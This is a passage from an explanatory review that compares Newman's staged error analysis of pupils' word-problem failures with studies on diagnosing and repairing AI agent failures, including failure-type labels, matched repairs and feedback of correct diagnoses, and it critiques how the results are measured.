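But Clements also warned against assuming that pupils with the same label need the same help, citing the 199 different wrong answers to 940 − 586.

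### Ten weeks of Counting On

Counting On, a New South Wales programme for pupils struggling with mathematics, has included Newman's method since 2007. White reports results for 1,213 pupils from 74 schools in 2008. Teachers recorded the stage at which each pupil failed a word problem, from 1 for reading to 5 for encoding, with 6 for a correct answer. After ten weeks of activities, the mean rose from 2.52 to 3.37. About 57% of the pupils moved up, 37% stayed at the same level and 6% moved down.

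White describes no comparison group, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the programme. The pupils also had ten more weeks of school and some practice with this kind of test. Teachers had selected them because an assessment showed they were struggling, and pupils who do badly on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next. Watson's children corrected 29% of their wrong answers within three weeks, apparently without teaching aimed at those errors. A similar group of pupils who waited ten weeks before joining would have shown how much scores rise without the programme.

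The mean is also hard to interpret, because it treats the stages as equally spaced points on a scale. Suppose 100 pupils all fail at reading. The mean rises from 1 to 2 if every pupil moves up to comprehension, although nobody has solved the problem, and it rises by the same amount if 20 pupils reach the correct answer and the other 80 make no progress. The number of pupils at each level before and after the programme would show a school which of these had happened, but White's table gives only the size of each pupil's change.

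Only one question was recorded for each pupil, and the stage at which a pupil fails depends partly on the question. Newman's method was also one part of a programme that covered place value and arithmetic. Even with a comparison group, the results would not have shown whether knowing a pupil's stage helped the teacher choose better activities.

### Predicting the next failure

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues tested a limited form of prediction with AdaMAST by asking two language models whether held-out runs had succeeded. The models received either earlier runs in full or the list of failure types that AdaMAST had drawn from those runs. On a mathematics test, the smaller model was right 92.5% of the time with a list based on 20 runs and 85.0% of the time with the 20 runs themselves.

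However, when the models had to check a run against every failure type before answering, their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because they predicted failure for too many successful runs. A reviewer who checks each stage for a breakdown could make the same mistake.

These predictions cover only whether a run failed. *ProbeAgent* comes closer to predicting how the next run will fail, by using the explanation of one failure to write new tests. For example, an agent that forgets to export its data analysis as a CSV file may also forget to export the results of a database query as JSON. The label "encoding" alone would be too broad for writing such a test, because the person writing it couldn't tell from the label which mistake to look for.

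Testing on new tasks matters because a repair may fix only the failures it was based on. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), agents updated their memory, written skills or harness using what they learned from tasks they had failed in all three preliminary runs. These updates repaired some of the original failures, but the improvement did not extend to unseen tasks.

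### From a label to a repair

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of failure indicates the right repair. They labelled the failures and matched each label to a repair before looking at any results, so the results could not influence the matches. A "skill" in this study is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, and a richer harness does more to help the agent, such as returning error messages and allowing retries.

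| Type of failure | Repair chosen in advance | Gain over the average of the other repairs, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Richer harness | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Capability, such as missing knowledge | Stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
| Procedural | Skill | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

The execution label was useful because, among repairs that kept the same model, a richer harness rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative. The larger gain for capability failures is less informative, because a stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, so a team could have chosen that repair without a diagnosis. The procedural label, perhaps the closest of the three to Newman's transformation, did not reliably indicate that adding a skill was the right repair.

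In 59.7% of comparisons, none of the repairs worked on its own. The team could label only 56.5% of the failures, so the results may not apply to the ones hardest to diagnose.

A much simpler label, whether the failure left a visible sign such as an error message or a badly formatted answer, was often more informative than the stage. On three question-answering tests, a harness that returned errors to the agent rescued between 24% and 77% of the failures with a visible sign, but less than 2% of the others. The difference was small on spreadsheet tasks (22% against 17%). Reviewers should also find it easy to agree on whether a transcript contains an error message.

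Jin and colleagues then had software predict the type of failure for each task and choose a repair to match. This approach succeeded on 40.1% of tasks, while one fixed combination of skill and harness succeeded on 45.3%. The software had to guess the type of failure in advance, so a reviewer with the transcript might choose better.

Trying a repair on a small sample worked well without any diagnosis. The team ran a weaker and a stronger model on 20 tasks from each benchmark, then used the stronger one for the rest of the benchmark only if it had scored higher. This approach scored 57.4 on average, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36% less.

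### Giving agents the correct diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues gave five models the correct diagnosis for each of the 270 failed runs in Fine-MFA and restarted each run just before the source error. The coarse version of the diagnosis identified the error, its stage and its mechanism. The detailed version also included the supporting evidence, including images, and explained how the error had spread.

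| Failures | Attempts | Recovered with coarse diagnosis | Recovered with detailed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images needed for the diagnosis | 725 | 238 (32.8%) | 256 (35.3%) |
| Text sufficient for the diagnosis | 625 | 179 (28.6%) | 175 (28.0%) |
| All | 1,350 | 417 (30.9%) | 431 (31.9%) |

The extra detail helped only with failures that needed visual evidence, where it rescued just 18 more of 725 attempts. Most of that gain came from the evidence, since agents did about as well with the evidence alone as with both the evidence and the account of how the error had spread.

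Every version of the feedback included the correct stage and mechanism, so the experiment can't show whether those labels helped. Some runs would probably have succeeded on a second try without any diagnosis, as some of Canale and Soulis's control runs did.

More than two-thirds of the attempts failed despite a correct diagnosis. One agent had to move a plum but picked up a plate. It received a diagnosis of this mistake, but on the second attempt it moved the plate again and stopped. Another agent had kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. After reading the diagnosis, it found the can but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

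### Repairs with and without a diagnosis

Several other systems feed diagnoses back to agents. *AgentDebug* looks for the root error and gives the agent corrective feedback. *AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) describes a related toolkit that also reruns the task. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent as it works. When the agent stops making progress or its reasoning departs from the evidence, it is shown a few lessons from earlier recoveries after similar failures. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main type of failure on each benchmark and allows only repairs suited to that type.

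None of these systems uses an ordered sequence like Newman's, and their results depend heavily on the comparison.

| Study | What the agent received | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDebug* | Feedback on the root error | Not named in the abstract | Task success rose by 26% in relative terms |
| Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues | A list of failure types to check for during coding tasks | No list; free-text reflection; the MAST list | Solved 35 of 50 tasks, against 25, 30 and 34 |
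| Ji and colleagues | Lessons matched to the current failure | An unaided agent; four monitoring methods; four methods that learn from past tasks | Scored 0.47 on a shopping test, against 0.17 unaided and 0.26 for the best monitoring method |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Repairs matched to the benchmark's main type of failure | A generic set of repairs; a mismatched set | Completed 70% of app-based tasks, against 62% and 65% |

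The 26% relative improvement for *AgentDebug* is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 20% to about 25%, or from 50% to 63%. The coding results from Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues suggest that named failure types make better feedback than free text. But those results come from a single run of 50 tasks, and using AdaMAST's own list led to only one more solved task than using the general MAST list.

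Ji and colleagues also took 200 runs at the point where Sentry intervened and continued each one twice, once with Sentry's guidance and once without. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of the continuations with guidance and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in 101. This shows that the guidance as a whole helped, but not how much the diagnosis contributed.

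Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the diagnosis better, because it changed only how Sentry chose its lessons. Compared with matching lessons to specific failure labels, performance fell by about 11% when Sentry matched them to the broad type of failure, by 19% when it drew on the whole collection without filtering, and by 29% when it picked lessons at random. A broad category, roughly as detailed as a stage, was better than none, but a more specific diagnosis was better still.

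The timing of the advice also mattered. When the agent could see all the lessons throughout the task, its score on the shopping test dropped from 0.36 to 0.30, even though Sentry intervened as before. Advice such as "broaden the search" is useful to an agent that keeps finding nothing, but it can distract one that has already found the right product.

A diagnosis may not help an agent that can't act on it. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested their agent on 134 simulated household tasks. It succeeded on 53 without a diagnosis, 52 with only the diagnosis, and 121 when the software also gave it a ranked shortlist of actions suited to the task. The shortlist helped little without the matching instructions, which didn't help at all on their own.

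Their results also show that a team can find a good repair without a diagnosis. On the household tasks, searching all the available repairs was as accurate as searching only those that fitted the diagnosis. The diagnosis left far fewer combinations to try, which could still be valuable when each trial uses a lot of resources.

### What stage percentages hide

Stage percentages depend on which tasks the team chose, just as pupils' error profiles varied from question to question, so the stage with the largest percentage isn't necessarily the one to fix first. A team that adds more tasks with ambiguous dates will see more comprehension errors, even if the agent hasn't changed.

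A count of first breakdowns also hides weaknesses at stages the agent rarely reaches. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It misunderstands 40, chooses a bad method for 30 of the 60 it understands, and misreports 15 of the 30 results it gets by a good method.

| Stage | Runs that reached it successfully | First breakdowns | Share of failures | First breakdowns if the agent understood every task |
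|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the task | 100 | 40 | 47% | 0 |
| Choosing a method | 60 | 30 | 35% | 50 |
| Reporting the result | 30 | 15 | 18% | 25 |
| **Total** | | **85** | **100%** | **75** |

A perfect repair for misunderstandings would only reduce the failures from 85 to 75, even though misunderstandings account for almost half of them, because most of the rescued runs would fail later. Reporting accounts for only 18% of the failures, but the agent fails in half of the runs that reach that stage. The example assumes that the tasks the agent misunderstood are no harder than the others at the later stages. If they are harder, the repair would prevent even fewer failures.

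Real agents can also fix an error and still fail the task. The agent that found the can after reading its diagnosis then put the can in the wrong place. On Jin and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, one model fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

To find the later weaknesses, a team has to get the agent past the first error, as Casey's interviewers did with pupils. It can correct that error, replay the run and record where the agent fails next. Doing this for a random sample of failures would show better than the original percentages how much each repair would help.
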